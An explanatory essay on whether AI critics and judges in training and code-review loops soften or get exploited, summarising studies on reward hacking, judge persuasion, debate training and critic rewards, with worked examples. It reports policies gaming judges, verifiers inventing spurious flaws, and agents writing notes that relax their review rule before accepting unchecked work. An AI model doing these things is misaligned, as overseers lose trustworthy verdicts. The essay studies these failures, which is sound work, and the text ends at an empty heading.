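# Whether AI critics soften inside training and review loops

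## How AI critics are used in training and review

An AI critic is a language model that looks for faults in the work of another language model. Developers use critics in training, where the critic's objections or scores help determine how the other model changes. They also use them in review, where the objections help determine whether a piece of work, very often computer code, goes ahead or is sent back for repair. Both uses have spread because models now produce more work than people can check, and some of that work is too hard for most people to check.

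All of this depends on the critic continuing to object to bad work. Over time, a critic might object less to the same flaws. Or the model being criticized might find ways to satisfy the critic without doing better work, in which case the critic's standards would hardly matter. Researchers can test both possibilities on tasks where an independent check can show whether the work was good.

### A bug on its way to a verdict

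*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". The check looks right, but the program would also open files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_old", because that path starts with the same characters.

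ChatGPT is the *policy* here, the model whose work is criticized and which changes in training. A *critic* is a model that reads the request and the program and writes objections. This critic quoted the faulty line, warned that a similarly named directory could get past it, and recommended a safer way to compare paths. It also criticized other parts of the program, and McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated how serious those problems were. The *judge* reads the request, the program and usually the critique, then gives a verdict, which can be accept or reject, or a score such as 0.2 out of 1. The judge can be a person or a model, and one model can be both critic and judge.

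In a training loop, an algorithm then uses the score to adjust the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the adjusted policy writes new programs. In a review loop, the weights stay the same, and the policy uses the comment to rewrite the line and submits the program again. In either loop, asking the function for a file in "/safedir_old" would show whether the flaw is still there. A check like this, which doesn't rely on the critic's or the judge's opinion, is called *ground truth*.

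### Reward, and how it goes wrong

Verdicts have their most direct effect in reinforcement learning. The policy attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the policy writes ten versions of the file function and three score well, later rounds will contain more programs that resemble those three. This happens whether the three scored well because they handled the directory correctly or because they shared some other feature that raises the score.

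*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes verifiable tasks, where a computer can work out the reward from unit tests or a known answer, from "fuzzy" tasks such as diplomacy or moral philosophy, which have no easy, objective check. The standard method for fuzzy tasks has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward.

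In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human raters. The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic. The project's AI judge read two answers to a request that invited a harmful reply and picked the better answer using one of about ten written principles, together called a constitution. A preference model learned from those choices and then scored the policy's answers. The AI supplied all the labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists both this method and a shorter one, in which the policy receives the judge's score directly as its reward.

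Any such judge makes mistakes, and the systematic ones are dangerous. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where a policy learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal. If a judge tends to pass programs that carry reassuring comments about security, training will yield more reassuring comments, whether or not "/safedir_old" is still open. This can happen without the policy planning to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

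Ye and Benton trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, using a grader of about the same strength to supply the reward. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert and also scored the stories. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at its peak, Qwen3-8B had improved only 8% as much as it did when trained on the expert's own scores. In a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research, the figure was 39%. Both experiments used a model's scores as the measure of true quality, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the rise and fall is typical of a policy that has begun to fit its grader's errors.

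### Critics whose score is the reward

A critic is most exposed when its own verdict trains the policy, as with Ye and Benton's grader. In a larger example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs that is both critic and judge. It lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. This score makes up most of the reward for the model that writes the proofs.

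The verifier needed training of its own first. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians had marked 0 would earn 0.5. Shao and colleagues saw a hole in this scheme. Faced with a bad proof, the verifier could collect the full reward by giving the right low score and then listing flaws that did not exist. Such a *spurious objection*, an objection to a flaw that the work does not have, costs nothing if the reward depends on the score alone.

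The remedy was another model, a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists are real and whether they justify its score. The meta-verifier's grade multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct score with an invented reason now receives little or no reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. However, a verifier trained on the meta-verifier's grades would be expected to do well on them.

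The proofs themselves are better evidence. Human experts graded the finished system's best attempts and judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the system scored 118 out of 120. A policy can evidently learn real mathematics from an AI critic's score. Using a separate critic helped. When Shao and colleagues prompted the proof-writing model to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the verifier easily found mistakes. They also retrained the verifier between rounds on proofs that had become hard to check, whereas Kenton and colleagues kept their judge's weights fixed throughout.

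### Critics that advise a judge

Critics were used earlier for a more modest purpose, helping people see what was wrong with an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to imitate critiques that people had written, without using a reward. Most of the work concerned summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was inside a video game.

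In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. To test whether people were simply agreeing with the critiques, Saunders and colleagues had some writers plant a subtle flaw. Readers with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without it, and writers accepted about the same share of their objections as valid (71% with help, 73% without). The models were also better at telling good answers from bad ones than at writing down what was wrong, and there was no clear sign that larger models were closing this gap. So a critic's failure to mention a flaw is only weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

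OpenAI trained CriticGPT, which it presented in 2024, with reward instead of imitation. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. One contractor changed a function that made several separate lists so that it made several references to a single list, and a change to one would change them all. Contractors then described each bug as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they had to verify that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. Each contractor also ranked several critiques of the program they had altered, which was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code because they knew what was wrong with it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to tune CriticGPT to score well on that model.

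For naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already caught, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's own critiques at almost the same rate. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone.

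In the same paper, CriticGPT made fewer and more accurate comments after reinforcement learning alone, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. It had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues restored the coverage with a search that generated many candidate critiques and favoured longer ones. The comparison with ChatGPT is not quite fair to CriticGPT, because ChatGPT had received far more training. CriticGPT was both more accurate and more complete than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

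The experiment also did not test the full loop, because McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to train a new policy on verdicts that CriticGPT had helped people reach. They could therefore only assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and they noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company had nonetheless begun work on adding such critics to its process for rating training data.

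In debate training, the critic's reward depends on a judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they called an empirical matter. In the version most relevant here, a proposer submits a piece of work and a critic argues that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues had an AI judge vote eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so if the proposer got six votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. For the file function, the critic would win votes by bringing up "/safedir_old", and a proposer that expected this would do best to fix the path check before submitting. Some versions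 add a rebuttal so that the proposer can answer a false accusation, but the critic is still rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its objection is true.

### Comments that go back to the author

A critic can also send its comments straight back to the model that wrote the work, without a judge. Bai and colleagues did this in the first stage of their method, where a model answered a request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, rewrote it, and repeated the cycle with other principles. The final versions became training examples, which made the review loop part of the training process.

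Software companies now run these loops on a very large scale, mostly to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports the total for one product. In August 2026, GitHub extended the same reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's code reviewer reads every pull request inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day outside it. They deliberately made it post fewer comments, because developers who get too many false alarms stop using the tool. They consider a comment worth posting only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the time a person spends checking the comment and the expected harm from a false alarm.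 For the automated checks that supply reward when a coding model is in training, they prefer to catch more bugs even if that means more false alarms, because no one has to spend time on those false alarms and the model may learn from a missed bug. They warn against using one model for both review and training.

The author and the reviewer in this system are the same underlying model given different tasks, so the model might learn to get past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this and rely on indirect signs. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer "remains similarly effective". They may be right, but these figures cover only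 the comments the reviewer made and leave out any flaws it missed. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex.

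## What counts as a softened critic, and what only looks like one

Suppose an AI reviewer objects to 38 of the first hundred programs it reads and 24 of the next hundred. The second set of programs may be better, or the reviewer may be missing more of their bugs. We can't tell which from the number of objections alone.

The bad outcome gets its name, "the domestication of dissenters", from *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), an account of Thomson's years as an East Asia specialist in the US government. When George Ball, an Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. From time to time they asked for his views, listened, and kept escalating. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good about having given him a full hearing. He also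 acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster without Ball.

A *domesticated* critic still takes part in training or review but no longer gives flawed work a low score or sends it back for repair. It may still write intelligent objections, as long as they don't affect what happens to the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which compares successive versions of the same judge models, reports something close to this for Mistral 3.2, whose scoring broke down while its written reasons stayed intact. The usual measure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of flawed work that the judge accepts, which many papers call the false-positive rate. Domestication implies a decline, so a critic that has accepted half of all flawed work from the start is weak but not domesticated.

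The decline can happen in two ways. The first is *softening*, in which the critic changes and objects less often to the same flawed work. This can follow from retraining, a new model version, or a long exchange that the critic remembers. The second is a form of *judge exploitation*, which means winning verdicts through the judge's errors rather than through better work. Here the critic stays the same, but the policy learns to produce flaws that the critic accepts. For example, a softened critic would pass the function that also opened files in "/safedir_old", though it once objected to it. An exploited critic would still object to that function, but the policy would now be writing a different one, with a flaw the critic misses.

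### Thirty-eight objections, then twenty-four

This is the full version of the opening example, with invented numbers. Of the first 100 programs the policy submits, 40 are flawed. The critic objects to 32 of the flawed programs (80%) and 6 of the 60 sound ones (10%), for a total of 38 objections. After more training, the policy submits another 100 programs, and the critic objects to 24. At least three explanations fit this drop.

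| | Flawed programs | Flaws caught | Spurious objections | All objections | Flawed programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 32 | 6 | 38 | 8 |
| Better policy | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Softened critic | 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 22 |
| More persuasive flaws | 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 22 |

A drop in spurious objections could explain only part of the change, since the critic had raised just six of them to begin with. If the policy now wrote 30 flawed programs and the critic caught 24 of them with no false alarms, the total would again be 24, and both models would have improved.

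The reason so many explanations fit is that the acceptance rate mixes three quantities:

acceptance rate = accuracy × true acceptance rate + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

A judge's acceptance rate is accuracy × true acceptance rate + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate. Accuracy is the share of submissions that are sound, and the true and false acceptance rates are the shares of sound and flawed work that the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) breaks down a judge's pass rate in the same way. At the start, the acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A better policy that raises accuracy to 0.8 brings it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A softened critic or more persuasive flaws could instead raise the false acceptance rate to 0.55, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.76. A developer who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell which change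 occurred, because the other three quantities are unknown.

Ground truth supplies the missing numbers. If a test suite shows that 80 of the new programs are sound, the policy has improved. If only 60 are sound, as before, the critic is accepting 22 flawed programs, up from 8.

The developer also has to choose the right answers to check against ground truth. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes policies trained on judges' verdicts. In one case the judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, with no detectable gain in accuracy, although the experiment could not rule out a small one. Yet accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 setups. The difference arose mostly because the policy sampled its answers with some randomness in training but gave its most likely answer on the held-out problems. Training made the random samples agree more often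 with the most likely answer, which got no better. Someone who checked only the training answers would have concluded that the policy was learning to solve more problems.

### Old and new critics on old and new work

Developers can't tell from ground truth alone whether the critic softened or the flaws became more persuasive, because either change would leave 22 flawed programs accepted. To find out, they need to have kept the old critic and the old programs. They can then run both critics on both batches and count the known flaws each critic catches.

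| | Old critic, old flaws | New critic, old flaws | Old critic, new flaws | New critic, new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better policy | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Softened critic | 32 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| More persuasive flaws | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

If the critic has softened, the new critic does worse than the old one on the same batch. If the flaws have become more persuasive, the same critic does worse on the new batch than on the old one. Both can happen at once, and then the four counts, one for each critic on each batch, show roughly how much each change contributed.

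When the critic's weights are frozen, only the comparison between batches remains. Zhou made this comparison on grade-school mathematics, using an answer key hidden from the judge to identify wrong answers. A frozen 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. An 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 44% and 93%, respectively.

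A rise like that can also happen because the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, even if it hasn't learned to persuade. Suppose that, of the 40 original flaws, the critic caught all 20 of the obvious ones and 12 of the 20 subtle ones. If the policy then stops making the obvious mistakes, the critic still catches 12 of the 20 subtle ones, but its false acceptance rate doubles from 8 in 40 to 8 in 20, although nothing has got worse. Looking at the number of flaws as well as the rate helps tell the two cases apart. In Zhou's experiment the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the judge was accepting more of them.

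To compare critics, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the answers and human scores stay the same, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can change only if the judge does. Li tested this on a real case in which one Gemini model replaced another as judge and was more lenient. The method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. The usual industry practice of repeating a standard significance test whenever new data arrives raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

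However, Li's fixed set covers only half of the table. It contains none of the policy's new flaws, so it would not show whether those had become more persuasive. If the alarms for the judge and the product go off close together, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge, without dividing responsibility between the two.

The same comparison can make a useful critic look bad. A critic that trains alongside the policy may get good at catching the policy's current flaws and forget how to catch the ones from months ago. It then objects less often to the old work, so by definition it has softened. But it still stops the flawed work it receives, and it isn't domesticated unless the old flaws come back.

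### Why expect domestication at all

This worry predates most of the experiments. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano, who co-authored the debate proposal, argued that powerful optimization would pull easily measured targets away from what people care about. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints would suppress complaints, and companies that aim for profit would capture their regulators. In a second scenario, about AI systems that seek influence, Christiano warned that automated safeguards would come under the same pressure as the systems they were meant to contain. On the policy's side, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) claims more specifically that optimization pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

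*The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on AI, cites Vaughan's sociological work on the normalization of deviance, in which an organization absorbs one anomaly after another without escalating any of them, until people treat warning signs as noise. As a remedy, the paper proposes making disagreement part of routine procedure. Ball's case is a reason to doubt that this is enough, because his disagreement was already routine, and that may have made it easy to tolerate.

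The argument for expecting domestication has four premises:

1. Objections are costly to whoever sets the reward or has to revise the work.
2. Training or selection responds to that cost.
3. Persuading the critic is sometimes easier than fixing the flaw.
4. Nothing independent corrects the drift.

Each objection from the critic lowers the policy's reward. The critic softens if its own training responds to that loss. Even when the critic cannot change, the policy can try to avoid the loss, for example by persuading the critic not to object.

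**Critics can be penalized for objecting.** Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI for harms or do closely related work for *Organization Matters*. Testing often began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise the boss was already hinting that the defending team should win. Human devil's advocates can also end up disliked or isolated, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). An AI critic doesn't need to be liked, but developers who find its objections burdensome can penalize them through its reward or feedback.

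Feedback can penalize a critic for following its review rule, even if nobody intends it to. In an experiment in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents each complete a task and then review each other's work, ten times. The rule is to accept only after reading the other agent's complete work log. The agents' messages are too short to include the log, so the rule requires them to reject. But the feedback counts a verdict as right if it matches whether the work was correct. Because the work is correct 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong 87% of the time.

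If p is the chance that the work is correct, accepting it blindly earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). With p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points against 1.3. Luo and colleagues also considered an extra penalty for accepting bad work, on a scale where a right verdict otherwise earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Rejecting becomes the better choice only when the penalty is larger than

(4p − 2) / (1 − p),

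which is about 11 here. If 95% of the work were correct, it would be 36. So as the policy gets better, a critic that insists on evidence loses more by it. Blind acceptance would also make the critic's verdicts more accurate, right 87% of the time instead of 13%, while stopping none of the flawed work. A developer who tracked only the accuracy of the verdicts would record an improvement.

Critics rewarded for objecting, such as those Kenton and colleagues trained through debate, may object too much. Ghosh's *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulated a company through nine technology eras from 1990 to 2040, with an AI "Red Team" attacking every proposal. In one of the four runs, the Red Team set numerical conditions for stopping each project, the board adopted them every time, and the company spent fifty simulated years on pilots without building a product. The AI judge gave this run the highest average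 score for the historical eras because the scoring rewarded discipline and ignored missed opportunities. One run is weak evidence, especially when the same model played the company and the judge, but it shows a critic becoming harsher.

**Training or selection responds.** The consequences of a verdict change nothing unless they affect the critic or the people who choose it. Luo and colleagues analysed transcripts from an earlier study in which agents could change only through their memory. 98 of 100 agents built on a Qwen model wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Luo and colleagues then trained a model of this kind with a reward based on evidence. Accepting without the log lost a point, and rejecting without it carried no penalty. When the log was available, a correct verdict earned a point. On held-out tasks, the share of rounds in which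 both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%.

The feedback in those tests was the same as before and contradicted the trained agents' rejections just as often, but the agents had mostly stopped responding to it. They wrote fewer notes relaxing the rule, and when they did write one, their next verdict followed it 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained model.

People can also favor a critic that objects less when they decide which one to use. OpenAI, for example, made its code reviewer comment less so that developers would keep using it. Thomson described similar behavior among officials, who kept quiet on one issue so that colleagues would still listen to them on the next. He called this the "effectiveness" trap. Commenting less may be better for a code reviewer if the comments it drops are mostly false alarms. To find out, developers would have to measure both how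 often it accepts flawed work and how often it objects to sound work.

Training a model to persuade a judge is sometimes easier than training it to answer correctly. Zhou's control experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. With the same data and training algorithm, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while rewarding the judge's approval raised approval by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

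A policy that is usually right has less to gain from persuasion. Zhou points out that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, because a judge can do no worse than accept every wrong answer. For a policy that is 90% accurate, the gap can be at most 10 points. Zhou's measurements fit this. The gap was between 53 and 64 points when the answer format suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept its accuracy low, and about 9 to 13 points when the policy reasoned step by step. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the policy mostly answered truthfully, acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy. The limit applies to how many flaws get through, not how serious they are, so a single accepted flaw in a thousand programs could still expose a company's files.

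**Nothing independent corrects the drift.** Adding a second critic does not guarantee independence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than those of different people. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a proposal for red teams that advise company boards, describes a related "capture risk" in which a red team comes to depend on the organization it reviews. The paper proposes independence rules to reduce this risk but concedes that they do not remove it.

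Independence from the work under review may matter as much as independence from its author. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute each answer before ruling on it, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The effect is large, but it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem and on the answers being easy to compare. It is less clear what a judge should commit to before reading a short story or a research plan.

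*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) borrows the separation of duties from human institutions. One AI checker sees a draft's sources and verifies its facts. Another judges the argument, and the software prevents it from seeing the sources. The fact-checker classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, so it was still objecting. But that figure comes from the checker's own judgments, every agent came from the same model family, and Waites did not run a controlled comparison with a system that lacked the separation.

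Ground truth is a more dependable correction if someone acts on it. Kenton and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem but, except in one comparison run, used the answers only for measurement, to imitate tasks that have no answer key. In the runs without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the reference answers less and less as training went on. Because these measurements had no effect on the reward, the policy continued to exploit the judge.

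## How a critic's reward can teach it to stay silent

A critic can learn to stop objecting to bad work even when its reward is based on ground truth. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took every reward in its first experiments from an answer key, but some of its critics still learned to leave wrong answers alone. The reward depended on whether the policy's answer was correct after it read the critique, not on whether the critic had judged the original answer correctly.

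### Three rewards from one answer key

In each training cycle, the policy answers a question, the critic writes a critique that judges whether the answer is right and suggests how to improve it, and the policy reads the critique and answers again. Xi and colleagues taught the policy to follow critiques and then froze it before reinforcement learning. Since only the critic changed during that stage, any drop in its objections to wrong answers must be softening.

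For a preliminary study, Xi and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as both policy and critic. The critic first learned to imitate critiques from a related model. Xi and colleagues then tried three rewards, each combined with a penalty for moving too far from that starting point. If R(y) is 1 when the first answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and R(y′) is the same for the revised answer, the rewards are:

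- revision reward = R(y′)
- change reward = R(y′) − R(y)
- correction reward = 1 if the policy fixes a wrong answer, 0.2 if it keeps a right one, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

| | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer kept | Wrong answer still wrong | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

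With critics trained on the revision and change rewards, the policy abandoned fewer right answers but fixed only slightly more wrong ones. Xi and colleagues call these critics overly conservative because they encouraged the policy to keep its original answers. The correction reward made the critic aggressive, which led the policy to fix more wrong answers but still change right answers to wrong ones.

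Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. The conservative critics presumably got worse at judging wrong answers, which is softening in the strict sense.

### When silence pays

Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards fail because they depend on the policy's answers and overlook the critic's ability to judge. A simple model, not from their paper, shows how such rewards can favor silence. Let q be the critic's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, f the chance that an objection fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that an objection makes a right answer wrong. Suppose the policy doesn't change answers that the critic approves.

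Under the revision reward, silence earns 1 − q on average, the chance that the answer was right already. Objecting earns qf + (1 − q)(1 − b). Objecting therefore pays only if

q / (1 − q) > b / f.

If an objection fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones, b/f is 1.5, and objecting raises the expected reward only if q is above 0.6. A critic that puts the chance of an error at 55% will do better by approving the answer. The change reward has the same threshold, because it only subtracts R(y), which the critic can't affect.

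The correction reward pays just 0.2 for keeping a right answer, so spoiling one costs the critic much less. The condition becomes

q / (1 − q) > 0.2b / f,

and the threshold falls to about 0.23.

For example, among 100 answers with q = 0.5, about 50 are wrong. If the critic objects to all 100, the policy fixes 10 wrong answers and spoils 15 right ones, which leaves 45 right instead of 50. The revision reward therefore favors silence, by 50 points to 45. Under the correction reward, objecting earns 17 points, 10 for the fixes and 7 for the 35 right answers that survive, while silence earns 10. The correction reward therefore favors objecting, even though the objections spoil more answers than they fix.

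Qwen2.5-3B got 66% of GSM8K problems right without a critic, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have to set q to 0.34 every time. With these invented values of f and b, it would approve everything under the revision reward and object to everything under the correction reward. Real critics can tell some right answers from wrong ones, but the rewards push them in these directions when they are unsure.

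Rewarding silence at q = 0.55 makes sense for revision, because silence leads to more right answers. But if a developer uses the same critic to decide which answers to approve, and treats its silence as approval, the developer will approve some that the critic rates as more likely wrong than right.

As in Luo and colleagues' experiment, objecting earns a critic less reward on average as the policy improves. When the policy is right 90% of the time, a critic with no other information should object only if an objection is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

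A policy that gives in easily also makes b larger. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the answering model to handle criticism better. They found that rewarding only the final answer did little. Their own reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer after criticism and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and subtracted 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38% to 51% for a 4-billion-parameter model. In the simple model, a steadier policy would make objecting worthwhile more often, but Xu and colleagues did not test this because they used ready-made feedback instead of training a critic.

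### A critic that kept objecting

The revision reward doesn't always produce a quiet critic. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it for competitive programming, in a method called CTRL. The critic earned a point if the revised program passed all its tests. The policy was again frozen. Its first attempts passed only 7.9% of the time on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. One round of criticism from the trained critic raised this to 11.8%, and five rounds raised it to 16.2%. The critic also prompted larger rewrites than the policy's self-criticism did.

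The low pass rate may explain why this critic didn't learn to stay silent. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained only on example critiques led the policy to fix about 4% of its wrong programs and break about 38% of its right ones. Because 92% of the programs were wrong, this still meant slightly more programs fixed than broken. If half had been right, the same rates would have meant about ten times as many broken as fixed. These figures come from the test problems, and the balance on the training problems may have been different.

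Reinforcement learning with the revision reward then improved the critic's advice. Fixes rose from 3.5% to 4.7% of all programs, and spoiled programs fell from 3.0% to 0.85%. The critic's verdicts hardly changed. Its average score for recognizing passing and failing programs had risen from 61 to 69 when it learned from examples based on test results, and it stayed at 69 after reinforcement learning.

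### Paying for the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues' remedy was to reward the critic for judging correctly. In the first stage of Critique-RL, the critic earns

r_dis = 1 if its verdict matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise,

minus the penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The policy's revision doesn't matter yet. In the second stage, the critic's objective is

R(y′) + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL,

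where KL measures how far the critic has moved from its first-stage version, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term. *RefCritic* (2025) had already combined rewards for accurate verdicts and useful revisions.

In the simple model, the verdict reward moves the threshold toward 0.5, where the critic objects whenever it thinks an answer is more likely wrong than right. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, where they report that the choice made little difference. With the invented values of f and b, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.56 or 0.52. That change is small, and it would rarely affect the decisions of a critic that is nearly certain about most answers, so much of the benefit probably comes from better judgment.

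On three sets of math problems, the full method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, by an average of 9.0 percentage points over no critic and 3.9 points over CTRL. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the critic's verdicts were correct 83% of the time, against 69% for CTRL. A second round of both training stages raised this to 86.5%, so repeating the training did not weaken the critic.

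The best evidence that the revision reward can damage a critic's judgment comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of the method. After the first stage, verdict accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, was 68.2%. When Xi and colleagues ran the second stage without the verdict reward or the link to the first-stage critic, accuracy fell to 61.6%, about where it had been before any reinforcement learning. With both kept, it rose to 69.9%. On MATH, the drop without them was only one point.

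Some of this could be noise. Replacing the revision reward with the change reward in the second stage shouldn't affect the critic's incentives, yet it moved verdict accuracy on AQuA by 1.5 points. The 6.6-point fall is much larger, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the critic was accepting more wrong answers or rejecting more right ones.

The results are clearer on harder problems with a stronger policy. Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critics with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on TheoremQA, a set of problems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Only 21.6% of the policy's first answers were right, so a critic that approved every answer would give the right verdict 21.6% of the time. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the range of false acceptance rates consistent with the other figures.

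| Critic's training | Revised answers right | Verdicts right | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 29.8% | 24.4% | 69–96% |
| CTRL | 29.0% | 21.3% | 73–100% |
| Critique-RL | 30.4% | 51.1% | 35–62% |

The CTRL critic accepted at least 73% of the wrong answers. The critic trained only on examples was nearly as bad, so most of this weakness existed before reinforcement learning, and calling the CTRL critic softened would be an exaggeration. The policy still gained more than seven points when it revised its answers with either critic's comments, though it may just have benefited from a second attempt. Judged by revised accuracy alone, all three critics would have looked about equally good.

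Critique-RL reduces the problem but does not remove it. On the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, a critic trained with Critique-RL gave the right verdict on 30% of the policy's answers. Only 6.7% of those answers were right, so the critic must have accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong ones.

News summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score each one and rewarded the critic more the closer its own score came to the reward model's. The critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale. This shows the critic learned to predict the reward model, including any mistakes it makes.

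### Faults that a check can confirm

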